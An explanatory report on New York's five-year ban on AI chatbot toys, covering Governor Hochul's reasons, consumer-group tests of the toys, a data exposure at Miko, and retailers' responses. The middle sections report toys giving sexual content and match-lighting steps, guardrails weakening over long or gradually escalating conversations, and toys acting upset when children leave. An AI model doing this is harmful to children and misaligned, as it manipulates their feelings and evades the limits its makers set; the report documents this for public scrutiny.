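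Hochul's office cited a consumer group's tests of toys for children aged 3 to 12. It said some toys acted upset when a child had to leave, some could record a child's voice or scan their face, and the toys had few or no parental controls, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*.

In these statements, Hochul did not mention any child injured by a toy. When she signed the companion chatbot law in October, she had said there were "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Her case for the toy ban was therefore more preventive. The toys had behaved badly in tests, and she wanted to act before they did the same with more children.

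### Which of her reasons support a ban?

At the shop, Hochul put the most stress on toys saying harmful things to children, a problem that would normally call for safety rules rather than a ban. For example, the federal phthalates law, which supplied the ban's definition of a toy, restricts those chemicals but still allows plastic toys to be sold. New York could similarly have required filters and testing, and penalized companies whose toys talked to children about sex or matches.

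A safety rule for AI toys would be harder to enforce than a limit on phthalates, which a laboratory can measure, because nobody can check every reply a language model might give. Hochul's office said that the toys' safeguards weakened as conversations went on, so a toy might pass a ten-minute test and fail after an hour. If no company can prevent this, a strict safety rule would keep all of the toys off the market anyway, and a ban is simpler. However, Giella reports that U.S. PIRG described the guardrails on Curio's Grok rocket as strong. If one small company can build strong guardrails, the state could presumably require them of the others.

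The law also fits this reason badly, because it covers toys that act as companions, whatever they talk about.

Emotional manipulation is a better argument for a ban, though it depends on what Hochul meant. If she meant particular tricks, such as a robot that sulks when a child wants to go to dinner, the state can prohibit those tricks. If she meant that a young child should not have a machine for a friend, no filter solves the problem, because a child might become more attached to a well-behaved toy than to a rude one. The law's definition is closer to the second meaning, but supporting that position requires evidence about how these friendships affect children over several years, which is harder to get than a recording of a toy discussing matches.

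Of the four reasons, privacy is the weakest argument for a ban. The state could instead require a button that the child holds down to talk, limit how long companies keep recordings, or stop companies from sharing them. The ban also does not cover all of the problem, since a talking rabbit with an always-on microphone would remain legal if it did not act as a companion.

A lack of regulation is a reason to write rules, and it can justify a temporary ban if the state needs time to write them, but this law does not require anyone to do so. "Unregulated" was also an exaggeration by November 2026. New York's safeguards for AI companions had been in force for a year, and Hochul had signed the October law four weeks earlier, though it would not take effect until January. Neither law was written specifically for toys, so she may have meant that toys had no rules of their own.

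Together, Hochul's reasons make a decent case for acting quickly. Only her objection to artificial friendship clearly favors a ban over good safety rules, and she mentioned it briefly.

### Did she explain the ban or the five years?

In the statements that Hughes, Giella and TechSpot quote, Hochul did not compare a ban with a safety standard or say what she expected to be different in 2032.

The five-year period had been in the bill from the start, so it was not Hochul's idea. She could only accept it, veto the bill or negotiate a later change.

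It was Gounardes who explained the time limit at the signing, describing it as a chance to study the toys and develop safeguards. R.J. Cross of U.S. PIRG similarly told Giella that she liked that the ban was a pause, because companies, shops and regulators could use it to work out what role AI should have in children's lives, "if any". Cross thought there could be room for toys that are really educational, but said current products are general-purpose chatbots designed to be a child's friend.

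The five-year limit suits Gounardes's argument better than Hochul's. Gounardes argued that companies had not yet proved the toys safe, which leaves open the possibility that they will. Hochul said that some toys on sale were already harmful. If so, the obvious policy is to keep those toys off the market until somebody fixes them, however long that takes. Five years is a reasonable compromise between the two positions, though the exact length seems arbitrary.

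### How her position changed

In March, Hochul's office promised only to review the toy bill if it passed both houses. Governors' offices routinely say this about unfinished bills, so it is little evidence of what she thought. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill between then and the signing.

Hochul had already proposed milder restrictions in her January 2026 package on children's online safety. Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) reports that the package included disabling certain AI chatbot features for children, wider age verification, default settings for children on social media, and parental limits on children's spending. Under this approach, much as under the October law, a company could keep offering its chatbot to children if it turned off the worst features.

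By signing the toy ban, Hochul accepted a stricter approach for one product. Her office relied on U.S. PIRG's latest toy tests, published earlier in November, when it announced the signing. The tests may have made the decision easier. But the group had published similar findings a year before, and the legislature had passed the bill in June without the new tests, so it is hard to know whether they changed her mind or gave her better examples for a decision she had already made.

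### Her other AI measures

Hochul's concern about AI companions goes back at least to November 2025, when New York's safeguards for them took effect. The safeguards, part of that year's state budget, require companies to look for signs that a user may be suicidal. She argued that young people were turning to AI for friendship "in a time of unprecedented loneliness", which put them at risk of "poor social development and dire outcomes" (WSHU, 2025). She also said that the systems store users' preferences and that their makers design them to keep people engaged.

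This is a fuller version of the point about manipulated feelings in her toy statement, and it comes closer to an objection to the friendship itself. At the time, though, she was mainly worried about teenagers and used the argument to support safety standards. A three-year-old may be less likely than a teenager to know what a chatbot is, which could explain why she went further with toys, but she did not make that comparison in her quoted remarks.

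The next month she signed the RAISE Act on advanced AI models. She had first proposed changes to the bill that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls a complete rewrite, and for a while treated them as her best offer. Legislative leaders got her to strengthen that proposal before she signed. Afterwards she wrote on X that she, unlike the federal government, cared about protecting people from the harms of AI.

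In September 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office and said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

On 28 October, Hochul signed the law on unsafe chatbot features for under-18s, along with a bill on baby monitors. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported that companies must block "harmful features", including pretending to be a friend.

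In November she set up a state center to test AI systems. Its researchers will examine whether the systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results, or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The study that lawmakers cut from the toy bill in May included several of the same questions, so the center could do part of that work during the ban, although the questions about child development would need different researchers.

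Hochul used the signing to announce her next plans for AI regulation, which will be a key topic of her State of the State address in January (Wilson, 2026). Hughes reports that she plans safety standards for the most advanced models, which would place independent experts inside AI companies to check compliance and require that humans stay in control of the technology. These standards have little to do with toys, but a toy shop in the week of Black Friday was a good place to draw attention to her plans for AI.

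### What does the toy ban add to the October law?

The October law already prohibits most of the behavior Hochul complained about, including explicit conversations with children and features that make them emotionally dependent. It applies to chatbots in both toys and apps, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, 52 days before the toy ban. During those 52 days, it will be the main state protection for a child with a new AI robot.

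The toy ban's main addition is that it applies to the sale of the product. Under the October law, a company can sell a chatbot bear as long as it blocks the prohibited features, and the state may not learn that a feature still works until a child has used it. The toy ban makes it illegal to sell the bear if the company designed it as a companion, so the attorney general can act before a child has a bad conversation with it.

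The toy ban also avoids the problem of verifying users' ages. MultiState says the October law, as the legislature passed it, required age verification. An app may have millions of users, and the company has to work out which of them are under 18. A toy manufacturer doesn't have to do this because it has already decided that the product is for a child.

A sales ban is also easier for shops to follow. A large retailer that cannot tell which toys are legally companions can remove the whole category, though it may then remove toys that the law allows. Amazon told reporters that it would restrict sales of AI toys in places that prohibit them, according to TechSpot.

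The ban adds less for a company that redesigns its toy to comply with the October law, since the toy may then fall outside the ban as well. In that case, the ban is mostly a second penalty for companies that ignore the October law. Hochul's office made the ban sound broader, describing it as covering toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids". A parent who heard that would reasonably expect the redesigned toy to be banned too.

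### The political setting

Hochul signed the October law six days before the 3 November election, in which she was seeking another term, and the toy ban three weeks after the vote. The dates fit MultiState's suggestion that she might leave controversial AI bills until after the election, but they are weak evidence. Many bills are not signed until late autumn, and the week of Black Friday was an obvious time for a warning about toys. She also signed the October law before the vote, so she clearly did not think that restricting children's chatbots would lose her the election.

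Hochul doesn't sign every bill that regulates technology. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her as balancing progressive policies, which groups such as labor unions support, with policies from industry. In December 2025 she signed several bills on AI and social media but rejected one on health data privacy. Willard and Campbell (2026), in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, discuss the toy ban alongside her recent veto of another bill to regulate AI.

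The toy ban was probably an easier decision for Hochul than the RAISE Act. It protects small children, and most of the companies that lose sales are little-known toymakers, while the large AI developers lose only some customers for their models. TechSpot describes New York as the second state to act, after California, so Hochul avoided the political risk of going first. These differences may help explain why she accepted an outright ban on chatbot toys after insisting on weaker rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, though they don't mean her stated reasons were insincere.

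## Do tests of the toys bear out what Hochul said?

Tests partly support what Hochul said. In 2026, U.S. PIRG's researchers got sexually explicit answers from two of the seven toys they tested, and found that two listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. Miko, which makes another of the seven, had left thousands of its robot's replies to children where anyone could download them. So Hochul was right that some toys on sale could do the things she described. It is much less clear how often children encounter this behavior or how it affects them.

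### How U.S. PIRG tested the toys

The group has tested chatbot toys two years in a row. In 2025, Murray and colleagues bought four: Curio's Grok rocket, FoloToy's Kumma bear, the Miko 3, and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not stay online long enough to be tested properly, so the results cover the other three.

The researchers talked to the toys without any children taking part and looked at four things: unsuitable content, features that encourage a child to keep playing or grow attached, privacy, and parental controls. They asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation and later on. Because a toy's answers vary, the researchers presented the ones they received as a sample.

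For the 2026 report, published in mid-November, the group tested the rocket, the bear and the Miko 3 again, along with four other toys. Researchers again talked to the toys themselves. Daily Voice and Giella give examples of what the toys said, but not how many questions the researchers asked or how long each conversation lasted, so the examples can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Seven toys are also a small part of the market. China alone had more than 1,500 AI toy companies in 2025, according to Murray and colleagues. U.S. PIRG campaigns for tighter rules on these products, so it has a reason to look for failures. But it also published good results for three of the seven toys, which makes the bad results easier to believe.

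### Do the toys talk about sex and dangerous objects?

Some of them do. The main 2026 findings, as Daily Voice and Giella report them, were:

- **GoLabs AI Panda:** gave sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.
- **Alilo Smart AI Bunny:** gave explicit advice about sex, and told a researcher where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags.
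- **Ily Yeti:** produced dangerous and mature content.
- **Kumma:** cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones.
- **Curio's Grok:** had strong guardrails, but listened to everything said near it while it was on.
- **Miko 3:** was "much less clingy" than the year before, and let parents turn the chatbot off.
- **Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet:** listened whenever it was on, and took photos of a researcher unexpectedly.

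Three of the seven toys therefore failed on content, and at least two did well. Hochul said "some toys", which is accurate.

Her office's claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations is also true of some toys. The researchers saw this in the panda and the bunny, but the Kumma bear's guardrails held. One likely cause is that the toymaker's instructions make up a smaller share of the text the model is using as the conversation grows. The questions can also become unsuitable gradually, so that each is only slightly worse than one the toy has already answered.

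The pattern was similar in 2025. When the researchers asked about sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge the question or suggest asking an adult. Kumma was the weakest of the three. When asked what cocaine was, it said cocaine is a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, arguably a decent answer for a ten-year-old. In longer conversations, though, one toy discussed sex in detail and brought up ideas the researchers had not mentioned.

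That toy was Kumma, and its behavior is the best support for Hochul's remark about toys "planting ideas", but that evidence is out of date. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules the day after the 2025 report came out, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time, according to the December 2025 news story *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The bear was back on sale by the time of that story, and U.S. PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. It still passed when tested a year later.

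Alilo did worse than FoloToy after a similar warning. When U.S. PIRG found in 2025 that Alilo's bunny gave explicit answers, a company spokesperson told NBC News that Alilo was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". The bunny failed again in 2026, and U.S. PIRG called whatever fix the company had made "insufficient". Some of the difference could be because FoloToy had lost access to OpenAI's models, while Alilo may not have faced anything comparable. A small company can make a large improvement within weeks, but parents have no easy way of knowing which companies have.

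#### How bad were the answers about dangerous objects?

Some of the toys' answers about dangerous objects are much more serious than others. In 2025, Kumma told a researcher that knives are usually in a kitchen drawer or a knife block, which most four-year-olds already know, and added that an adult should help. Curio's Grok refused nearly all of these questions, but did suggest looking in a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. The Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, gave likely places for plastic bags and matches.

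Instructions for lighting a match are worse, because a small child may well not know how. In 2025, Kumma gave detailed instructions, comparing the strike to strumming a tiny guitar, and told the child never to play with matches alone. It was running a model from the French company Mistral, which someone would have had to select on FoloToy's website in place of the default. The panda's instructions in 2026 also came with safety advice. Both toys explained the technique, although it mattered more that a child was asking.

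#### Did other testers find the same?

Tests of the toys broadly support what Hochul said. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, judged 27% of the replies in its own toy tests unsuitable for children, including some that involved self-harm or drugs. Every product it tested had guardrails.

Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush bunny sold for toddlers in Britain gave sexualized answers, and that the government, Amazon and eBay began looking into it. Three sets of testers have found unsuitable replies, so U.S. PIRG's methods are unlikely to explain the findings.

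### How often would a child hear this?

These tests can't show how often a toy says something unsuitable to a child at home, because testers deliberately ask about knives and sex, while children mostly ask about other things. The 27% figure describes replies in a risk assessment, where the questions presumably leaned toward risky subjects, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of what a toy says at home is unsuitable.

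A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one in every 1,000 things a child says to a toy is the kind of question a tester would ask, and the toy answers 27% of those badly. The child then hears a bad answer about once in 3,700 exchanges, which is once every ten or eleven weeks at 50 exchanges a day. But if 10,000 children own the toy, they hear about 135 bad answers a day in total. A regulator could reasonably want the toy off the shelves even if a parent could reasonably say that it has never done anything wrong.

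The true numbers could be much higher or lower than these. Murray and colleagues doubted that young children could get some of the worst answers. They mention a *New York Times* reporter whose friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, but only after a lot of prompting.

The explicit conversations probably belong in the same category. A three-year-old is unlikely to ask about sexual practices, let alone keep asking until the guardrails weaken, though an older child might do it for fun. But small children are curious about fire and may ask about matches unprompted. The answers about matches and bleach therefore seem more relevant to ordinary play than the explicit ones, which got more of Hochul's attention.

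A child can also reach an adult subject by accident. In 2025, a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", and the robot misheard this as the name of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game for people aged 17 and over. It then explained in a cheerful tone how players taunt each other. The mistake did no harm, but speech software tends to be less accurate with small children than with adults, so such mistakes may be more common at home than in a test.

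Long conversations are probably also more common at home than in tests, since a child may keep the toy on all afternoon, while a tester works through a list of questions.

### Do the toys manipulate children's feelings?

In 2025, two of the three toys, including the Miko 3, sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving when they said they had to go. In some cases the Miko 3 expressed disappointment and shook, according to a U.S. PIRG finding quoted in two US senators' letter to the company (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). Miko had told the senators that its robots "recognize explicit stop commands and session termination cues". Both statements could be true, because a robot can recognize that a child is leaving and still express disappointment.

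At the signing, Hochul's office listed the toys' faults, including acting upset when a child leaves. The list closely matches the summary of the 2025 report, though the 2026 report may well repeat it. But the Miko 3, the clearest example of a toy that objected to a child leaving, had improved before Hochul signed the bill. The 2026 test found it much less clingy, which weakens that claim.

Some toys still try to hold children's attention in other ways. Giella reports that some toys in the 2026 tests used game-like rewards to bring children back. Common Sense Media found toys marketed as always-available companions but limited to 30 hours of free use a month, and objected for much the same reason as Gounardes's office. In 2025, Miko charged $14.99 a month for extra games and videos, and its robot introduced itself as the child's "best buddy" straight out of the box.

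At least some of the toys did use emotional tactics. "Manipulate" also suggests that the tactics work, and a test in which an adult says goodbye to a robot can't show whether they work on children. A five-year-old might stay for another hour because the robot looks sad, or might find its shaking funny and leave.

In a poll for Common Sense Media, nearly one in five parents wanted AI toys to be friends or provide emotional comfort, while more than half did not. In the same poll, 79% were concerned about difficulty in setting limits on the toys. Many of the parents who want a toy to be a friend must share that concern, unless nearly all of them are in the other 21%.

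### Do the toys put children's privacy at risk?

Hochul's privacy claim is the best supported of her claims, although privacy was her weakest reason for choosing a ban over rules. The evidence doesn't depend on an adult asking leading questions, and one of the privacy failures involved real children.

The Ropet pet had a setting called Minor Mode, which the company says stops the toy from taking new photos. The toy still took photos of a researcher when the setting was on. This is perhaps the clearest failure in the 2026 tests, because the company had specifically promised that this would not happen.

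Always-on microphones are harder to judge because the tests don't establish how long the companies keep the recordings or whether anyone else receives them. Murray and colleagues warned that criminals could use a recording of a child's voice to make a convincing copy, and that scammers have used copied voices to persuade parents that their child had been kidnapped. Some Amazon listings in 2026 advertised toys that could copy a family member's voice.

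The office's claim about face scanning is correct for at least the Miko 3, which is designed to recognize faces. In their letter, the senators quoted Miko's privacy policy as allowing the company to store biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years after a family last used the product. The policy also mentioned data on users' "emotional states", and the senators asked what that meant.

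#### The Miko data exposure

The exposure was discovered because Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Miko in December 2025 with questions about safety and privacy. In its reply, the company promised, among other things, to limit the data it collected. To check this, the senators' staff recorded the network traffic between a Miko 3 and the company's servers.

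They found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the robot's spoken replies since December 2025. The senators estimated that there were thousands of conversations, and possibly tens of thousands.

The stored data held only the robot's half of each conversation, so a scammer could not have used it to copy the children's voices. But a friendly robot uses a child's name and repeats what the child has just said. *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, says the replies often included names and details of conversations.

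Miko took the store of files offline after it received the senators' letter of 11 February 2026. That supports the senators' account, since the files had evidently been online. Leaving them there was an elementary mistake. The letter does not allege that anyone misused the files, and there is no known victim, but a parent whose child had told the robot about trouble at home might still be worried.

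When the senators asked about compliance with the federal law on children's online privacy, Miko had also pointed to its certification by kidSAFE, a private program. The senators asked what testing kidSAFE had done on the robots before the certification. They also sent questions to Curio and FoloToy. FoloToy had told them it used various safeguards against inappropriate content. In a follow-up letter, also published by Senator Blackburn's office, they asked whether its toys record when nobody is pressing the talk button and how long it keeps transcripts.

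### Can parents control the toys?

In 2025, U.S. PIRG found that parental controls were limited or missing. Miko told the senators that parents could set time limits for the Miko 3, but the group had found that the limits applied to a companion phone app and not to the robot, and that parents got misleading information about how long a child had been using it.

The option to turn off the Miko's chatbot is an improvement because parents can keep the games without the unscripted conversation. It doesn't help parents who want to allow the chatbot for half an hour a day, which is probably what more parents want. U.S. PIRG was still asking toymakers for more parental controls.

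### Is anyone checking the toys before they go on sale?

Hochul called the AI in these toys unregulated, although toys in general are regulated. For example, federal law limits the lead in a children's toy to 100 parts per million, and inspectors can stop a shipment that exceeds the limit. There is no equivalent limit on what a toy can say, so a toy bear that passes every chemical test can still explain how to light a match.

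OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that its policies require businesses using its models to "keep minors safe", that it offers them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors for violations. However, it suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group published its conversations with the bear. Either OpenAI's monitoring had missed those conversations or the company had not acted on what it found.

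Shops have mostly reacted to bad publicity too. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the products that the 2026 report had flagged, according to Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026). In early December, Amazon went further and adopted screening that Ulanoff compares to its checks on fire extinguishers and life jackets. Mortimer reports that at least 28 chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

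"Unregulated" was an exaggeration, but Hochul was close to right on this point. When the 2026 tests came out, outsiders were still finding failures in toys already on sale.

### Have the toys harmed children?

The tests can't answer this because no children took part in them. Hospitals track some toy injuries, and Murray and colleagues estimate that toy-related deaths and emergency-room injuries among American children aged 14 and under total at least 150,000 a year. Those figures can include a child who swallows a battery, but they would leave out one who practices conversation less because a robot always agrees. They might well include a burn but not the fact that a toy had explained matches to the child.

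Murray and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it was too early for long-term studies or robust data on how AI chatbots affect children. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, similarly complained that month that toys were arriving with "no regulation and no research", in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. A year later, R.J. Cross of U.S. PIRG said the full effects would not be known until the first children raised with AI companions had grown up.

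These critics of the toys all concede that they cannot yet prove lasting harm. They argue that companies should not experiment on children in the meantime. That is a reasonable view of who should bear the risk, and it is close to Gounardes's case for the ban, but it is weaker support for Hochul's description of the toys as "dangerous".

The advice to parents is also precautionary. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media told parents of children under five to avoid AI toys and urged "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) uses the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and argues that AI toys often break it. A child with an ordinary bear has to invent both sides of the conversation, but a chatbot supplies one of them. This plausibly matters for imagination, but a rule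 of thumb doesn't measure how much.

#### What about benefits?

There is also little evidence of benefits. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a chatbot improved elementary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, and early research in which chatbots effectively tailored lessons for college students. Neither involved a toy. The researchers noted that such results may require specialized teaching systems, whereas the toys use general-purpose chatbots. Still, a toy that helped a child practice a second language would be worth having, and New York's ban could cover it if it also acted as a companion.

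Miko has made larger claims. It said on its website that three months of active use led to gains of more than 55% in speaking proficiency and 46% in physical activity, and to 55% more engagement with schoolwork. The senators asked whether a specific study supported the numbers.

Even if one did, the claim would need a comparison group. Young children's speech improves over three months anyway, and children who "actively used" the robot may already have been keen to talk and learn. Claims of harm have the same problem. If lonely children are more likely to get a robot companion, a survey could find that children with robots are lonelier even if the robots had no effect.

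A better study would randomly assign some families to get the toys right away and others to wait, then compare the children's language, play and friendships over a year or more. It would also record what the toys said in ordinary use, so that measured numbers could replace the invented ones in the calculation above.

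## Why does the ban start after the holidays, and what were parents told to do?

The ban starts after the holidays because Hochul signed the bill three days before Black Friday and the law takes effect 90 days later. She does not appear to have explained publicly why she signed it then and not in the summer. For this holiday season, she advised parents to check the toys themselves. By early December, Amazon and eBay were removing many of them from sale.

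### When does the ban start and end?

The ban takes effect "on the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law", according to the New York State Senate's copy of the bill. Hochul signed it on 24 November 2026. Counting from the next day, the ban starts on Monday 22 February 2027.

The law expires five years after that, on 22 February 2032. Hughes described the ban as lasting "through 2031", which leaves out about seven weeks. For shoppers this is a fair summary, because the ban covers the holiday seasons from 2027 to 2031.

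The late start did not shorten the ban, which still covers five holiday seasons. A five-year ban that began just before Black Friday 2026 would have ended just before Black Friday 2031 and covered the same number. The later start gives companies one more Christmas to sell the toys, and families can keep using the ones they buy.

### Why did it miss the 2026 season?

Both houses had passed the bill by 5 June. For the ban to be in force on Black Friday, 27 November, Hochul had to sign the bill by 29 August, about twelve weeks later. She signed it almost three months after 29 August.

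The first version of the bill had a 60-day delay, but restoring it would not have saved the season:

| Date of signing | Start with a 90-day delay | Start with a 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| 29 August 2026 | 27 November 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
| 28 September 2026 | 27 December 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| 24 November 2026 (actual) | 22 February 2027 | 23 January 2027 |

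The longer delay would have affected whether the ban was in force on Black Friday only if Hochul had signed the bill between 30 August and 28 September. The ban missed the holiday season because she signed it 172 days after the session ended.

A wait of that length is normal in Albany. A New York Law Journal column (2025) describes the governor's bill signings as a familiar part of late December in New York.

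Neither Gounardes nor Kassay seems to have given a reason for the date. The closest thing to one is Giella's report that Hochul hoped the signing would highlight the toys' risks before families finished their shopping. That is a reason to sign before Christmas, but it doesn't explain why the bill went unsigned from June to November. Signing it in August would also have warned parents, and the ban would have been in force by Black Friday.

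California's ban, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, will also start after Christmas, on 1 January 2027, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026).

### What can shops sell until 22 February?

Under the toy ban, companies can still make chatbot toys in New York, restock them, advertise them and sell them at a discount until the end of 21 February. The only part of the law already in force lets officials write any necessary rules before the ban begins. From 1 January, the October law will restrict how the chatbots behave, but shops can still sell the toys.

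On 22 February, it becomes illegal to "hold for sale" a chatbot toy, and shops get no extra time to clear old stock. Any robots still unsold that day must come off the shelves. The wording may also cover a shop that stores them until the ban expires in 2032, though by then the company may have shut down the servers they need.

A shop can avoid the problem by returning its stock to the supplier or sending it to a state that allows the toys. Doing this before 22 February would be safer, because sending toys out of New York after that date might count as distributing them there. If the supplier is also in New York, returning the stock just passes the problem to the supplier.

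If a chatbot toy given at Christmas breaks and a parent returns it in March, the shop can presumably refund the money but cannot resell the toy. Replacing it could be illegal, since the law also prohibits "exchanging" chatbot toys. Online orders placed on 20 February and delivered on the 24th may also be illegal, so a careful seller would stop taking New York orders about a week before the ban starts.

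The risk to an independent shop is probably small, because the $15,000 daily penalty applies only to operators of the chatbots. A toymaker that runs its own chatbot and has a warehouse in New York has much more reason to clear its stock. Both kinds of seller have an incentive to cut prices in January and February, so the toys may be cheapest just before the ban starts.

Miko told Giella that it shares New York's commitment to protecting children and is working to comply with state laws. It did not say in that statement whether it would withdraw its robot from New York or redesign it.

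### What did Hochul tell parents to do?

Hochul told parents to look past a toy's packaging and find out how it uses AI. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* gives her three checks:

- whether the toy has a built-in AI companion;
- what information it collects;
- whether it can hold an open-ended conversation with a child.

BKReader's *New York Introduces Five-Year Ban on AI Chatbot Toys* adds a fourth, whether the toy has parental controls. This is sensible, since U.S. PIRG had found such controls lacking in many of the toys.

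Hochul was blunter at the news conference, where Hughes reported that she called her remarks "a warning" that some toys on sale could harm children. In the reported remarks, she asked parents to choose carefully but did not tell them to avoid AI toys altogether. Common Sense Media had gone further, advising against the toys for all children under five.

At the same event, she warned about harmful toys and advised parents to play with their children in a way that "stretches their imagination", TechRadar reports. Parents can follow that advice with any toy, or with none.

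### Can a shopper check these things before buying?

A shopper can check some of them. The third is the easiest to check because companies advertise open-ended conversation. Curio, for example, promises "endless" conversations with its plush toys. A toy that needs WiFi, a phone app and a monthly subscription is much more likely to contain a chatbot than one that needs only batteries.

Giella reports that Sherrie Rollins Westin, the chief executive of Sesame Workshop, has ruled out AI-powered toys of its characters because they could compete with the bond between adult and child. An official Elmo doll should therefore not contain a chatbot.

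It is harder to tell whether a toy has an "AI companion" as the law defines it, because the box is unlikely to cover every part of the definition. This hardly matters to most parents, who mainly want to know whether the toy is suitable for their child.

A shopper can check what information a toy collects in the company's privacy policy, which is usually online. But the policy only describes what the company intends or permits, and the toy may behave differently. The Ropet robotic pet, for example, took photos in a mode that was supposed to prevent them. R.J. Cross of U.S. PIRG told Giella that a recording may go to the toymaker, probably to the AI company behind the chatbot, and possibly to other companies after that. "You just don't really know where all that data is going," she said. A shopper could not have learned from Miko's packaging that its robots' replies were on a public website.

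Safety claims are difficult to check too. Miko told Giella that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose AI models on the company's own child-safety tests. It also cited its kidSAFE certification and said U.S. PIRG had named it in a 2026 report as having the most consistent guardrails. Parents can look up the report but have no practical way to examine the company's internal tests.

Independent tests are the best guide before buying, though they cover few toys and can go out of date because a company can change a toy's AI remotely. Brand reputation is often no help online, since little-known outside vendors sold most of the toys that child safety groups found on Amazon.

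The most useful check may only be possible after buying the toy, so it is worth keeping the receipt. Before wrapping the toy, an adult can set it up, talk to it for an hour and look through the settings. This would reveal more than reading the box, but it would not catch everything, because the weaker toys failed only after long conversations.

### What did the letter to Amazon and eBay ask for?

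On 23 November, the day before the signing, more than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jamie Iannone of eBay. Fairplay, Set@16 and the British charity Alliance 4 Children released the letter. The signatories included the developmental pediatrician Jenny Radesky, the television parenting expert Jo Frost and the former British health minister Andrea Leadsom, according to the Fairplay press release *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026).

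The coalition had four requests:

- suspend all listings of toys with generative AI chatbots that are aimed at children under 16 or likely to be used by them;
- keep the toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's psychology, development and privacy;
- stop listings that present chatbots as children's friends or as trackers of "emotional growth", and correct contradictory age labels;
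- warn customers who have already bought the toys, and offer them refunds.

These requests go well beyond New York's law. They cover teenagers up to 15 and any toy with a generative AI chatbot, whether or not the toy acts as a companion. The law also does nothing for families who already own such a toy. The coalition could not enforce its requests, but it asked for a reply by Christmas so that it could pass the answers on to Congress, the British Parliament and parents.

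The coalition argued that the toys should be shown to be safe by the companies before children get them, "not withdrawn one at a time after harm is found". Gounardes made a similar case for the ban. This requirement could keep the toys off sale for many years, because nobody can test the effects on a child's development in a few weeks.

### How did the retailers respond?

Amazon acted within nine days. Fairplay announced on 2 December that the company was "far along" in removing most toys with AI chatbots (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). The story was in the wider press by the next day. Fairplay listed Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol among the brands affected.

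That list includes Curio, whose rocket did well in U.S. PIRG's tests, and GoLabs, whose panda failed badly. Amazon was therefore removing most of a category, going further than when it removed individual toys that testers had flagged.

Amazon told U.S. PIRG that brands need its approval before selling AI toys on its site and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements, but it did not promise to keep the toys off the site for good. Rachel Franz of Fairplay complained to Giella that it was unclear how this approval would work, and that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks". Amazon was more definite about California, saying it would not sell the toys there once that state's ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

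eBay took two days longer but adopted a broader policy. On 4 December it prohibited the sale worldwide of toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", in the words of a spokesperson quoted by Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. Amazon's removals apply only in the United States and Canada, and Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, reports that Fairplay wants the company to extend them to its other sites.

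Walmart promised less, telling Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that do not meet its certification requirements, so it can still sell those that do.

Fairplay credited the letter and pressure from parents for the results at Amazon and eBay. The letter may well have helped, but it arrived less than a week after U.S. PIRG's test results and about five weeks before California's ban. NBC News had also tested toys and found that a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, would describe gang rape and executions in graphic detail. Amazon had several good reasons to act in the same fortnight, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

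Amazon and eBay closed their marketplaces to AI toys more than eleven weeks before New York's law required it. They acted too late for Black Friday, and parents could still buy the toys from other shops or directly from some toymakers. Neither company appears to have agreed to refund families who had already bought one.

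## What do opponents say, and could the law still change?

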